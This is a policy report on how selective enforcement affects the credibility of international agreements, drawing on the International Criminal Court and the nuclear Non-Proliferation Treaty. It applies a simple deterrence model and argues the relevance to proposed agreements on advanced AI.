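# Selective enforcement and the credibility of future international AI agreements

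## What selective enforcement is and how it can weaken an agreement

Selective enforcement means acting against some breaches of a rule but not comparable ones, for reasons unrelated to the breach. Police do this when they ticket speeding drivers in one district and ignore them in the next. Between states, the usual reason is power. A government escapes investigation, sanctions or attack because it is strong or because a strong ally protects it. In this report, such a government is called a protected state.

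Complaints about selective enforcement are common in the law of war, human rights, trade and arms control. They are also relevant to the international agreements that governments and researchers have proposed to limit or monitor the most advanced artificial intelligence. The United States and China lead in building this technology, and both are permanent members of the UN Security Council, where either can veto an enforcement resolution. Most of the evidence on whether a rule can hold when everybody expects its most important parties to go unpunished comes from older agreements.

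A double standard means judging like cases differently. In diplomacy the phrase is mostly an accusation, which governments make when they think selective enforcement is unjustified. *International Law and State Allegations of Double Standards* (Lewis 2025) examines more than 900 such accusations from UN General Assembly records between 2000 and late 2024. Research assistants at Harvard Law School searched the records for the phrase and related terms such as "hypocrisy", "selectivity" and "impunity", then read each statement in context. Lewis used these statements to develop a working definition of an allegation of double standards as a claim that someone treats similarly placed actors or situations unequally, in making, interpreting or enforcing international law, without a principled basis and at the expense of equality or impartiality.

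A mixed group of governments has made the charge, including Iran, Cuba, Russia, Brazil, India, Benin, Israel and the United States. Lewis sorts the claims by their apparent purpose, which may be to reproach a government for betraying a principle, to present an unequal outcome as a symptom of a faulty institution, to blame the structure of the legal system itself, or to allege that powerful states use law as a tool. Lewis also offers questions that governments can ask about any such claim, including whether it concerns a specific rule or institution and whether it includes a demand for some change. These questions help separate a complaint that somebody could fix from a general grievance. As Lewis acknowledges, they cannot show whether a claim is true or sincere, or how common such claims are.

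Unequal treatment does not prove that anyone broke the law. The international lawyer Anne Peters, in Verfassungsblog's *The Double Effect of “Double Standards”* (2025), points out that states have no general duty to treat one another equally, to denounce violations or to impose sanctions. Germany may tie its aid to Syria to schooling for girls without asking anything similar of Saudi Arabia. However, a particular regime can create a duty to act evenly. Peters gives the UN Human Rights Council as an example, and finds it troubling that since 2006 the Council has condemned Israel 108 times and Russia eight times.

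### Three things that look like selective enforcement

An unequal obligation is a rule that openly binds some parties more than others, like those in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors enforce that treaty evenly if they hold each group to the duties it accepted, even if the bargain is unfair. Impartial inspections can't fix an unfair bargain, which has to be renegotiated. Unequal terms can also lead to selective enforcement. The veto is an unequal right that all UN members accepted in the Charter, and it makes enforcement selective whenever a permanent member uses it to shield a friendly state.

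Scarcity is harder to tell apart from a double standard, because no enforcement body can pursue every breach. Ratner (2025), in *Double Standards in UN Political Bodies*, argues that selectivity differs from double standards, and proposes that the Human Rights Council choose its investigations by the gravity of the violations. Members could also weigh their staff's capacity, the prospects of success and the risk of making matters worse. Enforcement would still be uneven, but for reasons that apply equally to allies and rivals. A practical test is whether a body that gives a reason for leaving one case alone also leaves alone the other cases to which that reason applies. Budget arguments often do badly on this test. Ezirigwe (2025), in *Double Standards in International Law*, observes that the International Criminal Court's prosecutor cited cost when setting aside alleged crimes by US forces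 in Afghanistan, then six months later opened the court's largest investigation ever, in Ukraine, with money that member states had earmarked for it. The shortage may well have been real, but if donors decide which shortages to relieve, they also decide whom the court pursues.

Lawyers call the use of another's crimes as an excuse *tu quoque* ("you too"), more commonly known as whataboutism. Even a true accusation is no defence, because one state getting away with a massacre has no bearing on whether another committed one. Hughes and Labuda (2025), in *International Law and Double Standards*, note that the same complaint can serve as a call for more consistent law or as a shield against criticism, so the speaker's motive doesn't determine whether the inequality exists. The remedy the speaker wants is more informative. A government that wants the law applied to its rival as well is asking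 for more enforcement, while one that wants its own case dropped is asking for less.

### Four stages at which inequality can enter

Every agreement goes through the same four stages. Someone decides whom the rule binds, and someone monitors some or all of the parties. A board, court or committee decides who has broken the rule, which is called a finding of non-compliance, and then someone may impose a consequence. Parties can be treated unequally at each stage, and what could correct the inequality depends a good deal on the stage where it occurs.

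At the watching stage, much depends on the trigger, meaning the event or actor that starts an investigation. The Human Rights Council's Universal Periodic Review examines every UN member in turn, whether or not anyone has complained, but its commissions of inquiry need a vote. Ratner sat on the commission that investigated the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, which by Ratner's account killed more people in that period than any other war. The Council created the commission in 2021 by 21 votes to 15, with 11 abstentions, and renewed it a year later by 21 to 19. Ethiopia refused to let the investigators in. It also courted the commission's sponsors, chiefly the European Union and the United States, by setting up justice procedures that Ratner calls superficial, and it secured an invitation to join the BRICS group alongside China and Russia. In 2023 the sponsors stopped pushing, and the Council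 let the inquiry lapse while violence was still spreading, although nobody had cleared Ethiopia.

A body that rarely investigates protected states can treat all its findings alike and still enforce an agreement selectively, because many of those states' violations never become findings. Counting judgments or sanctions therefore understates inequality that began with the choice of whom to investigate. Even if a monitoring system examines every state with equal care, enforcement can still be selective when the results go to a council where one member can block any response.

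### What holds an agreement together without a world police

How much selective enforcement weakens an agreement depends on why states keep agreements. Hurd, in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), gives three reasons for obeying a rule: fear of punishment, self-interest, and the belief that the rule is legitimate and ought to be obeyed. For agreements among states, the most important form of self-interest is reciprocity, where each state keeps its side because the others will abandon theirs if it doesn't.

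If states comply because of reciprocity, selective enforcement as such matters little. Each party cares whether the others are complying, and a breach by a state shielded from enforcement does its damage directly, by inviting others to breach in return. *The rational enforcement of international law* (Thompson, 2009), a review of Andrew Guzman's book *How International Law Works*, explains that reciprocity fails when nobody can exclude the violator from the agreement's benefits, or when the injured state cannot sensibly suspend its own compliance. For example, a government is unlikely to mistreat its own citizens because another government mistreats theirs. Reciprocity is strongest between two comparable rivals and weak in most treaties with many members.

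A state that expects punishment has reason to comply even if its neighbour is exempt. But some state has to do the punishing, and this creates what Thompson calls the sanctioners' dilemma. Every party gains when a violator is punished, but only the state that imposes the sanction bears the cost. In Thompson's game-theoretic model, a powerful state compares the harm it suffers from a breach with the material cost of sanctions, plus the political damage if other states oppose the sanctions as selfish. If the harm is smaller than the material cost, it never imposes sanctions. If the harm exceeds the material cost and the political damage combined, it imposes them even against opposition. If the harm falls between these two levels, its decision usually depends on whether other states will support it.

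Punishing a large trading partner costs more than punishing a small one, so the large one escapes, even if no one intends to enforce the rules selectively. Thompson's model also suggests that selective enforcement can reinforce itself. Other states support sanctions when they believe that the sanctioner is defending a rule. Each time a powerful state punishes an enemy and excuses an ally for the same conduct, that belief becomes harder to hold, and the next sanction becomes politically harder to impose, even if it is one that everyone should want.

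Selective enforcement does the most widespread harm by undermining an agreement's legitimacy. Hurd defines legitimacy as an actor's belief that a rule or institution ought to be obeyed, which may rest on the rule's content or the procedure behind it. A government can lose that belief by watching how others are treated, even if it has not been treated unequally itself. Appearances matter too, which is why, as Peters notes in the Verfassungsblog essay, procedural rules typically forbid even the appearance of bias. Once legitimacy is lost, coercion has to replace it. Hurd argues that coercion breeds resentment, makes later voluntary compliance less likely, and needs constant surveillance because people stop obeying when the enforcer looks away. How much legitimacy influences governments is disputed, and much of the disagreement about double standards comes from that dispute.

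### A simple model

The part of this that concerns penalties fits in a line of arithmetic. Call *p* the chance that a breach leads to punishment. For that to happen, someone must detect the breach, some body must then find the state in breach, and somebody must then respond:

*p* = detection × finding × response

Each factor is the chance of that step given that the one before it has happened. Detection and response are separate problems, as Iklé (1961) argued to arms controllers in *After Detection – What?*

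Suppose that monitors catch 80% of breaches by any state. When an ordinary state is caught, a finding follows in 90% of cases and a response follows 90% of findings, so the probability *p* that a breach draws a response is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.65. A protected state has allies on the board and a veto behind it, so a finding follows in only 40% of cases and a response to that finding in only 20%. Its *p* is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.2, or about 0.06, even though the monitoring is identical. Perfect sensors would raise *p* from 0.65 to 0.81 for the ordinary state, but only from 0.06 to 0.08 for the protected one. These numbers are illustrative and describe no actual treaty. Whatever the numbers, better verification, meaning the declarations, sensors and inspections by which parties check on one another, raises *p* only in proportion to the parties' willingness to act on what they detect, and it cannot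 create that willingness.

The chance of punishment for a breach is only half the calculation, because a state also asks what happens if it complies. Call *q* the chance that it suffers the penalty anyway, through a mistaken finding or because a rival wanted to attack it regardless. Assurance is a state's confidence that *q* is low. A state that breaches gains something and faces the penalty with chance *p*; one that complies gains nothing and faces it with chance *q*. Complying is the better choice when

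(*p* − *q*) × penalty > gain from the breach

Deterrence is the left-hand side, the gap times the penalty. Adding 0.3 to *q* does exactly the same damage as taking 0.3 from *p*.

| | Detection | Finding | Response | *p* | *q* | *p* − *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary state that trusts the agreement | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Protected state | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
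| Ordinary state with a powerful enemy | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

If the enemy's hostility pushes *q* to 0.6, the gap falls to 0.05, and the most exposed state has slightly less reason to comply than the best protected one.

The equivalence comes from the economics of crime. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) tested it in a laboratory in Milan. Students holding €10 could take another €10 from a stranger, at the risk of a €10 fine. When every thief paid the fine and no honest player did, 29% stole. When half the thieves escaped the fine, 81% stole. When every thief paid but half the honest players paid too, 87% stole. In a second study, where each student chose only once, 75% stole when half the thieves escaped and 92% stole when half the honest players were fined.

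So punishing the innocent did at least as much damage as sparing the guilty, and apparently more. Rizzolli and Stanca traced the difference to ordinary risk aversion, since a fine hurts more when it takes your last €10 than when it comes out of €20. The difference vanished once they evened out the stakes, and they found no sign of a special outrage at wrongful punishment. Students playing for small sums are very different from governments, but a government that complied and then lost a war has lost far more than €10, so risk aversion suggests a larger asymmetry among states. The laboratory's errors also fell at random, whereas a state usually knows whether it is protected or exposed and can plan accordingly.

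### Is uneven enforcement better than none?

Many people who accept all of this still think uneven enforcement is worth having, and the model mostly supports this view. In it, sparing the protected state does not change the deterrent on an ordinary state, which stays at 0.65. With nine ordinary states and one protected one, making treatment equal by sparing all ten would cut the deterrent on the nine from 0.65 to 0.06 and add nothing to the deterrent on the tenth.

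Cuba and Iran opposed renewing the Ethiopia commission in the name of avoiding double standards. For them, even treatment meant investigating no individual country. Ratner, a former member of the commission, replies that this commits the fault it condemns, because ignoring all violations, grave or trivial, treats unlike cases alike. He also credits the commission's first report with helping to push the African Union towards brokering the ceasefire of late 2022. He is hardly a neutral judge of that, but a rule of investigating everyone or no one would lose this sort of benefit. Peters adds that governments are already reluctant to call out violations because they fear being accused of double standards.

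A more cynical version of the defence is that governments vote according to their interests and appeal to fairness afterwards. If so, selective enforcement does little harm to an agreement beyond prompting some hostile speeches. Crisis Group, which works on preventing conflict, reports that historians of the UN do not take the organisation's quarrels over double standards too seriously, because the same quarrels went on through the Cold War.

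This defence is right about the narrow comparison, but it makes two questionable assumptions. The first is that *q* is small, when a state with the power to spare its friends may also be able to punish enemies who complied. Where *q* exceeds *p*, enforcement gives a state a reason to breach and is worse than no enforcement. The second is that ordinary states take no notice of how protected states fare, whereas considerations of reciprocity and legitimacy suggest that they do. Governments that come to see a rule as an instrument of its enforcers may refuse inspectors, withhold votes for sanctions or leave, which would lower the 0.65 itself. Those who design a new agreement also seldom have to choose between uneven enforcement and none, because they can write a narrower rule that they could apply to everyone.

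Settling this disagreement requires evidence of how states behave, because a government planning a breach has every reason to complain of hypocrisy first. Such evidence would show whether other parties breach more, obstruct inspectors or withdraw after a protected state conspicuously goes unpunished, compared with parties to similar agreements where this did not happen. Survey experiments can isolate how learning of a double standard affects public support, but public opinion is only indirect evidence about compliance. For *q*, the most informative evidence is what governments did after states in a similar position complied and suffered anyway. Offering the complainant a procedure that covers everyone can also test whether the complaint is sincere. Chile told the General Assembly in 2010 that the Universal Periodic Review, to which Chile itself must submit, avoids double standards. Cuba and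 Iran objected to investigations of individual countries but, as Ratner notes, apparently not to the Council's separate standing item on Palestine.

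## The International Criminal Court and the charge of selective justice

The International Criminal Court (ICC), which began work in The Hague in 2002, tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. It has 125 member states. The United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined, and most of the court's troubles stem from their absence. African governments have long accused its prosecutors of pursuing the weak and leaving the strong alone. Since 2023 the court has also angered strong governments because its judges have issued warrants for their leaders and allies. The ICC is therefore one of the few institutions whose history allows a comparison between the harms of selective enforcement and the harms of trying to be less selective.

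### How a case reaches the court

The *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, a treaty adopted in 1998, gives the court its powers. Under Article 12, the court has jurisdiction if the alleged crime took place on a member's territory or if the accused is a member's national. A non-member can also accept jurisdiction by declaration. Libya did so in May 2025 for crimes on its territory from 2011 to the end of 2027, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators. A government that stays out of the treaty and commits its crimes at home is therefore ordinarily outside the court's jurisdiction. Weak states can stay out too, so this limit on whom the rule binds is not in itself selective enforcement.

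The gap is much wider for the crime of aggression. Amendments adopted in 2010 bar the court from trying a non-member's nationals for aggression, even when the victim is a member, and members may opt out by declaration. The text of the amendments thus makes the obligation unequal, which is why the court can charge Vladimir Putin with war crimes in Ukraine but not with starting the war.

Even when the court has jurisdiction, a case can start in only three ways under Article 13. A member can refer a situation, meaning a place and period in which crimes seem to have occurred. The UN Security Council can also refer one. The prosecutor can also open an investigation without a referral, but only after a panel of judges agrees there is a reasonable basis for it.

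A referral by the Security Council needs no link to a member's territory or nationals, so it is the one route to crimes that a non-member commits at home. It is also the route that powerful states can influence most. Three of the five states with a veto have not joined the court, yet they can vote to refer other countries' officials to it while rejecting its authority over their own. The Council referred Darfur, in Sudan, in 2005 and Libya in 2011. Both resolutions exempted personnel from other non-member states who took part in Council-authorised operations there. Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria in 2014, and the Council has made no referrals since Libya.

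Under Article 16, the Council can also suspend any investigation or prosecution for 12 months, and it can renew the suspension without limit. Here the veto helps the court, because any permanent member can block the resolution that a suspension requires. A single great power therefore cannot stop a case this way by itself.

The International Criminal Court may not take a case that is insufficiently grave or that a state is genuinely investigating or prosecuting. The second limit, called complementarity, is easier to use for states with working courts, but poor countries have also used it. In March 2026, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action, appeal judges sent the case of Edmond Beina back to the Central African Republic because a special court there was able to try him. Within these limits, the prosecutor chooses which suspects to pursue and how many investigators to assign. Outsiders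 cannot easily check whether the prosecutor neglected a case because it was weak or because it was inconvenient.

Finally, the court has no police, so it relies on its members to make arrests. The judge Antonio Cassese called an earlier war crimes tribunal a "giant without arms and legs", according to Völkerrechtsblog, a German international law blog. The court has issued more than 60 arrest warrants since it opened, and 32 defendants were still at large in early 2026, according to the University of Minnesota's *International Criminal Court*. In the simple model's terms, the court does most of the monitoring and makes most of the findings, while the response is left to its members, each of which has its own friends and trading partners.

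### Counting the docket

Between 2004 and 2014 the court's prosecutors opened nine investigations, all in Africa. The first investigation outside Africa, in Georgia, opened in 2016. *Unity at any cost?*, from the Institute for Security Studies (ISS), an African research organisation, describes the backlash from African governments and the African Union between 2009 and 2015. That backlash was factually right about where the investigations were, but they look different when sorted by what triggered them.

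| Trigger | First nine investigations (2004–2014) | Next nine (2016–March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Referral by the government of the territory | Uganda, DR Congo, Central African Republic (twice), Mali | Palestine, Lithuania (over Belarus) |
| Referral by other members | None | Venezuela, Ukraine |
| Referral by the Security Council | Darfur, Libya | None |
| Prosecutor's own initiative | Kenya, Côte d'Ivoire | Georgia, Burundi, Bangladesh/Myanmar, Afghanistan, Philippines |

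African governments requested five of the International Criminal Court's first nine investigations, and Côte d'Ivoire's government had accepted the court's jurisdiction before the prosecutor acted. Only the investigations in Kenya, Darfur and Libya began without a government's request or acceptance, and the UN Security Council referred Darfur and Libya to the court.

Enforcement can still be uneven when a government invites the court to investigate. A referral covers everyone in the territory, including the government's own army, but investigators need that government's help to travel and find witnesses. In Uganda, which referred itself, every public warrant has named a commander of the Lord's Resistance Army, the rebel group that the government was fighting. The Congolese government asked for an investigation in April 2004, and according to the ICC's *The Court Today* (2024), the first person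 convicted was Thomas Lubanga, for conscripting children into a militia. Self-referral gave governments a way to have their enemies prosecuted abroad. The bias in the early docket therefore favoured African governments at least as often as it hurt them, which complicates the complaints of those that now say they are persecuted.

Of the next nine investigations, only the one in Burundi is in Africa. The Geneva International Centre for Justice's *Resilient Justice* (2026) counted 12 situations under investigation early in the year, half of them African. In March the prosecutor's office opened another investigation, into the alleged deportation of Belarusians to Lithuania. By August, more active investigations were outside Africa than in it, Alice Banens of Amnesty International told the German broadcaster DW for *Why do most African countries stay with the ICC?* (2026).

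Everyone the court has convicted of an international crime so far is African. In October 2025, it convicted the militia leader known as Ali Kushayb in a Darfur case. Parliamentarians for Global Action note that this was the first conviction from any Security Council referral, twenty years after the Council referred Darfur to the court. Convictions usually come years after an investigation opens (almost eight in Lubanga's case), so those to date still come from investigations that prosecutors opened in 2014 or earlier.

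### The Afghanistan file

How prosecutors treat a protected state that has come within the court's jurisdiction is a better measure of fairness than geography. The clearest example comes from Afghanistan, a member since 2003. In March 2020 the court's appeal judges authorised an investigation of crimes there by all sides, including US soldiers and intelligence officers. The Trump administration imposed sanctions on the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, that September. A year later her successor, Karim Khan, set aside the American part of the investigation. According to Ziegler (2026), in *ICC judges close Afghanistan investigation covering alleged US war crimes*, he pointed to difficulties with evidence. He also cited cost, an argument that the Ukraine investigation soon undercut.

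The file was then inactive for five years. In November 2026 judges closed it, leaving only the inquiry into the Taliban, four of whose leaders face warrants. According to Reuters' *Judges close part of ICC Afghanistan investigations* (2026), the judges' reason was that prosecutors had not shown they could effectively investigate anything else in Afghanistan. The prosecutor's office has appealed.

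The decision came five weeks after the United States had put the whole court under sanctions, partly over this investigation, so it can look like surrender to American pressure. Some evidence against that reading is that the judges also closed the inquiries into former Afghan government forces and the local branch of Islamic State, which nobody in Washington wants to protect. Applying the same reason to unpopular suspects and to Americans looks principled, at least on its face. However, the prosecutors could not show a viable investigation partly because Khan had stopped pursuing it in 2021. His discretionary choice, which no judge had to approve, became with time a legal ground for closing the case. A state could therefore be protected without an acquittal or a veto if a prosecutor gave its case low priority and left it there.

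### Putin, Netanyahu and the objection to jurisdiction

In March 2023 the court's judges issued a warrant for Putin over the deportation of children from occupied Ukraine. In November 2024 they issued warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza, and on the same day for a Hamas commander. Russia and Israel deny the allegations. A warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed a crime. Still, the judges acted against the leader of one nuclear power with a Security Council veto and the prime minister of a close ally of another.

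The warrants for Russian and Israeli leaders have the same legal basis. Neither Russia nor Israel is a member of the court, but the alleged crimes took place on territory whose government had accepted its jurisdiction. Ukraine did so by declaration, and Palestine by joining in 2015. A government that accepts this basis for one set of warrants needs a reason other than jurisdiction to reject the other set.

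Several Western governments struggled to respond consistently to the court's warrants for Vladimir Putin and Israeli leaders. President Biden called the Putin warrant justified and the warrants for Israeli leaders "outrageous". France had welcomed the pursuit of Russian suspects whatever their rank, but argued in November 2024 that Netanyahu had immunity because Israel was not a member of the court, although Russia is not a member either. Germany's justice minister said in 2023 that the country would have to arrest Putin if he came, but in February 2025 its incoming chancellor, Friedrich Merz, promised to find a way for Netanyahu to visit. Ireland, the Netherlands and Canada, however, said that they would honour the warrants for Israeli leaders.

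The requests for investigations follow the same pattern. About forty members, most of them European, referred the situation in Ukraine to the court within weeks of the 2022 invasion. Five members (South Africa, Bangladesh, Bolivia, Comoros and Djibouti) made a joint request about the Palestinian territories in 2023, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported.

Defenders of the distinction have a serious argument based on complementarity. Israel has independent courts that have tried soldiers and politicians, while Russia has no comparable check on its president. If Israeli prosecutors were genuinely investigating the same conduct, the case would belong to them. But Israel would have to prove this to the judges under Article 17. Complementarity does not allow other members to decide for themselves which warrants to honour, and France made a different argument.

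The American objection is more fundamental and has the merit of applying to both cases. Washington maintains that a treaty cannot give a court power over citizens of a state that never agreed to it, and that US military and federal courts hold Americans to account. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports this objection alongside the court's answer that it may try crimes committed on a member's territory whatever the suspect's citizenship. The reasoning resembles ordinary criminal law, under which a French court can try an American for a murder committed in France without Washington's consent. Members have in effect delegated part of that territorial power to the court.

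Critics reply that trying a foreigner at home differs from handing him to an international body in which his government has no voice, especially for acts he carried out as an official. This is a reasonable argument about what states should have agreed in 1998, but it is weaker as a reading of the statute they adopted. When members amended the statute in 2010, they added the exemption Washington wants for non-members' nationals, but only for the crime of aggression. Israel also objects that Palestine is not a state with criminal jurisdiction to delegate to the court. Al-Haq's *Palestine & The ICC* (2026), a Palestinian rights group's timeline, records that the prosecutor asked the judges to rule on the court's territorial jurisdiction before opening an investigation. The judges ruled in 2021 that it covers Gaza and the West Bank.

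### Who gets arrested

Police in Manila arrested Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, on the court's warrant in March 2025 and put him on a plane to The Hague the same day. He faces charges over thousands of killings in a campaign against drugs. Duterte had taken the Philippines out of the court in 2019, but the court keeps jurisdiction over crimes committed while a country was a member. In April 2026 the judges confirmed jurisdiction and all the charges, and they later set the trial to open on 30 November. It would be the court's first trial of someone from outside Africa.

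The case of former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte shows that the court can reach a leader outside Africa when he has lost his protection at home and no foreign government is willing to protect him. While Duterte's family was allied with his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., the Marcos government refused to cooperate with the court. After the alliance broke up, the government sent him to The Hague.

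Leaders who still hold power have travelled to member states and gone home again:

- South Africa let Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, leave in 2015 despite a warrant over Darfur.
- Mongolia received Putin in September 2024.
- Hungary received Netanyahu in April 2025 and announced its withdrawal from the court during the visit.

A friendly host country can also protect less prominent suspects. In January 2025 Italy released Osama Elmasry Njeem, a Libyan wanted by the court, and returned him to Libya without consulting the judges. Germany later arrested another Libyan suspect and handed him over to the court.

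Members that refuse to cooperate face almost no consequences. After judges reported Italy and Tajikistan to the Assembly of States Parties, the members' governing body, the Assembly's bureau invited a representative of each government to a meeting on the matter. Warrants do have some effect on suspects. Putin stayed away from a summit in Johannesburg in 2023 when South Africa might have had to arrest him. A travel restriction is a mild sanction for the alleged crimes, but a veto in the Security Council cannot remove it.

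### The campaign against the court

Russia responded to the Putin warrant by opening criminal cases against court officials and placing Khan and several judges on its wanted list. One of those judges, Tomoko Akane of Japan, has since become the court's president, and the United States has now put her under sanctions too.

The American measures have done far more damage than the Russian ones, because the court needs banks, software and insurers that do business in dollars. President Trump signed an order in February 2025 that the Treasury later used to sanction more than a dozen people. In July 2026 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, opened a campaign to dismantle the court "brick by brick". On 9 October the Treasury put the court itself on its sanctions list, which freezes any assets it has in the United States and bans Americans from dealing with it. Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end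 its threats, or we will end the ..." (Lee 2026, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*, Associated Press). Washington had used a quieter method against the appeals body of the World Trade Organization, blocking the appointment of new judges.

The Treasury issued four licences that soften the ban for now. Three cover information technology, the staff pension plan and the care of detainees. The fourth, which expires on 7 April 2027, allows the transactions that keep the court running. The State Department said the 180 days would give members time to make progress on American concerns, so the expiry date serves as a deadline for negotiation.

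Six weeks later the objection to the court gained two more powerful backers. After talks in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping issued a joint declaration that called the immunity of officials "paramount" and demanded that the court not abuse its jurisdiction, according to Meduza's *Putin, Trump, and Xi warn International Criminal Court against ‘abusing its jurisdiction’* (2026). In a sense this ended the double standard of the Biden years, when the American government approved of the warrant for Putin but condemned the one for Netanyahu. It now wants sitting heads of state exempt altogether. Cuba and Iran favoured this kind of levelling at the Human Rights Council, and it would leave Ukrainian and Palestinian victims equally without a court. At the same meeting the three leaders also called for talks on nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence, according to Salazar's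 *Trump, Putin y Xi Jinping cuestionan a la Corte Penal Internacional* (2026).

The court's members met in The Hague from 30 November to 7 December 2026. Their Assembly normally meets in New York in years when it elects judges, but the court's president was under US sanctions and some delegations faced visa restrictions. The bureau moved the session and cut it from 11 days to 8, as Jimenez Martinez explains in *Governing Under Siege* (2026). According to Reuters' *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026), all 125 members approved a contact group of up to 11 states, including the Netherlands, to talk to non-members and, as its priority, get the sanctions lifted. The group must report monthly and cannot make decisions for the other members. The members did not adopt the American demands to limit the court's power to investigate leaders. They also condemned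 pressure on members to withdraw, without naming the United States, according to 中国侨网's *国际刑事法院将与美谈判，力争解除制裁* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Japanese agency Kyodo.

The unanimity matters somewhat because the same governments had treated the two warrants so differently. It was easy to reach, though, because the resolution commits nobody to arrest anyone or to replace an American bank. The members will face a harder choice in April if the licence lapses.

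### Leaving the court

Some members have started to leave the court. Niger notified the UN of its withdrawal on 18 June 2026, and Burkina Faso and Mali followed on 24 June. All three have military governments and act together as the Alliance of Sahel States. Venezuela announced its notice of withdrawal on 24 July, and Chad did the same on 27 July. A withdrawal takes effect after one year, and a government can cancel it before then.

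| State | Notice | Was the court already examining crimes there? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi | 2016 | Yes | Left in 2017 |
| South Africa | 2016 | No | Cancelled in 2017 |
| Gambia | 2016 | No | Cancelled in 2017 |
| Philippines | 2018 | Yes | Left in 2019 |
| Hungary | 2025 | No | Cancelled in 2026 |
| Niger, Burkina Faso | June 2026 | No | Due in June 2027 |
| Mali | June 2026 | Yes, since 2013 | Due in June 2027 |
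| Venezuela | July 2026 | Yes | Due in July 2027 |
| Chad | July 2026 | No | Due in July 2027 |

Of the five governments whose year of notice has ended, two left the court and three changed their minds. Only the two that left were facing an examination of their own conduct. Five cases prove little, but they fit the suspicion that governments leave more often to escape the court than to protest against it.

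The Sahel governments disagree. Burkina Faso's notice described the court as becoming a "selective and politicized tool", and Niger complained of misuse. Human Rights Watch points out that the three notices omitted international condemnation of atrocities by the governments' own security forces. Soldiers, allied militias and foreign fighters have carried out mass killings of civilians during the governments' wars against Islamist armed groups. The court has jurisdiction over these atrocities until at least June 2027.

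The timing also fits badly with the stated reason. If selectivity drove states out, the Sahel governments should have left around 2012, when every investigation was in Africa. Instead, Mali asked the court to investigate its own territory that year, and Burkina Faso and Niger were among the seven West African states that backed the request. They are leaving now that most investigations are elsewhere and judges have issued warrants for Putin and Netanyahu. The governments changed in between, as soldiers took power in all three countries between 2020 and 2023. ISS reports that Burkina Faso's leader, Ibrahim Traoré, hinted at a break almost as soon as he took office in 2022.

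The three governments also left the Economic Community of West African States, and with it a regional court, in January 2025. That court's judges come from neighbouring countries, and the charge of sparing Israel or the United States does not apply to it. The governments also accused regional courts of serving imperial influence, however, and they promise a Sahel court of their own. At the UN, Mali's prime minister, Abdoulaye Maïga, said that the alliance still supported a multilateral system so long as every country belonged to it. Taken literally, this is a demand for more even enforcement, which suggests a sincere complaint. But leaving removes three countries from the system and adds none, and an army investigating itself is the least impartial option available.

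Chad's government said that the court's work had been "limited and unbalanced". Yet its decision to leave the court reportedly followed a US request to review its membership, according to *Wave of Withdrawals and New US Campaign Threaten Victims’ Access to Justice* (2026), a joint statement by the Coalition for the International Criminal Court and 136 other organisations. The coalition adds that Washington has threatened to cut foreign and security aid to countries that continue to support the court. If this is right, Chad used the charge of selective justice to help the state that benefits most from such selectivity. Venezuela's motives are harder to separate, because any of three things could have led it to leave. The court is investigating crimes there, the US campaign was under way, and in March the prosecutor had rejected Venezuela's request to treat American sanctions as a crime against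 humanity.

Of the court's 33 African members, 29 have given no notice of withdrawal. Some lack the capacity to try warlords and want a court that can. Christopher Isike, a professor at the University of Pretoria, told DW that others value the diplomatic credibility that membership brings. He thinks African governments accept international justice in principle and want it to be more universal. Attila Kisla of the Southern Africa Litigation Centre said the absence of any significant proceedings against people from powerful or Western states has hurt the court's image, but he did not draw the same conclusion from this as the Sahel governments.

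The complaint of selectivity is largely true, but it is mostly a poor explanation for the exits. It contributes indirectly, by giving governments an excuse. Traoré became popular by attacking Western imperialism and the institutions associated with it, and the message works because listeners can name the Americans and Europeans whom the court has never tried. If the court had an even record, the same soldiers would have had the same reasons to fear it but a much weaker excuse for leaving. The excuse matters more where a government has to justify its exit to voters, neighbours or donors.

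American opposition has damaged the court more than complaints of bias against Africa have. In more than twenty years, those complaints have produced considerable hostility, one completed African withdrawal and four that are pending, one of them reportedly at Washington's urging. Within two years of the warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant, the United States had moved to shut the court down. The warrants are not the whole cause, since American opposition is much older and the Afghanistan inquiry had already brought sanctions in 2020. But the court was safest from the great powers when it investigated only people whom none of them cared to defend, and it had little protection ready when it began to investigate others.

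The dispute with the Sahel governments can at least be tested. The Assembly's leaders have asked all three to remain members and invited them to a "meaningful exchange" about their concerns. The governments have until June 2027 to accept or to name a reform that would bring them back.

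## Nuclear non-proliferation: unequal duties and uneven findings

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) divides its members into two classes with different duties, whereas members of the International Criminal Court all accept the same basic duties. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It allows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to have nuclear weapons for the time being, and in Article VI they promise to pursue disarmament in good faith. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, Article IV gives them a right to civil nuclear technology.

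The inspections are unequal too. Tannenwald (2013), in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, points out that the five nuclear-weapon states accept them voluntarily and at only a tiny fraction of their facilities, whereas the chemical and biological weapons treaties put every party under the same ban. Tannenwald argues that states can tolerate an unequal rule if it rests on some principle. The NPT's principle is that the inequality is temporary and ends with disarmament. If non-nuclear states stop believing that, the rule letting only five powers keep nuclear weapons loses this justification.

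Governments were slow to accept even the inspections they had promised. A new member has 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but the average delay is nearly ten years, according to Kaplow's *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* (2015). Only 55% of members had a comprehensive agreement in force in 1995, rising to 87% by 2010. Many of the latecomers had no nuclear industry to inspect, so their delay mattered less.

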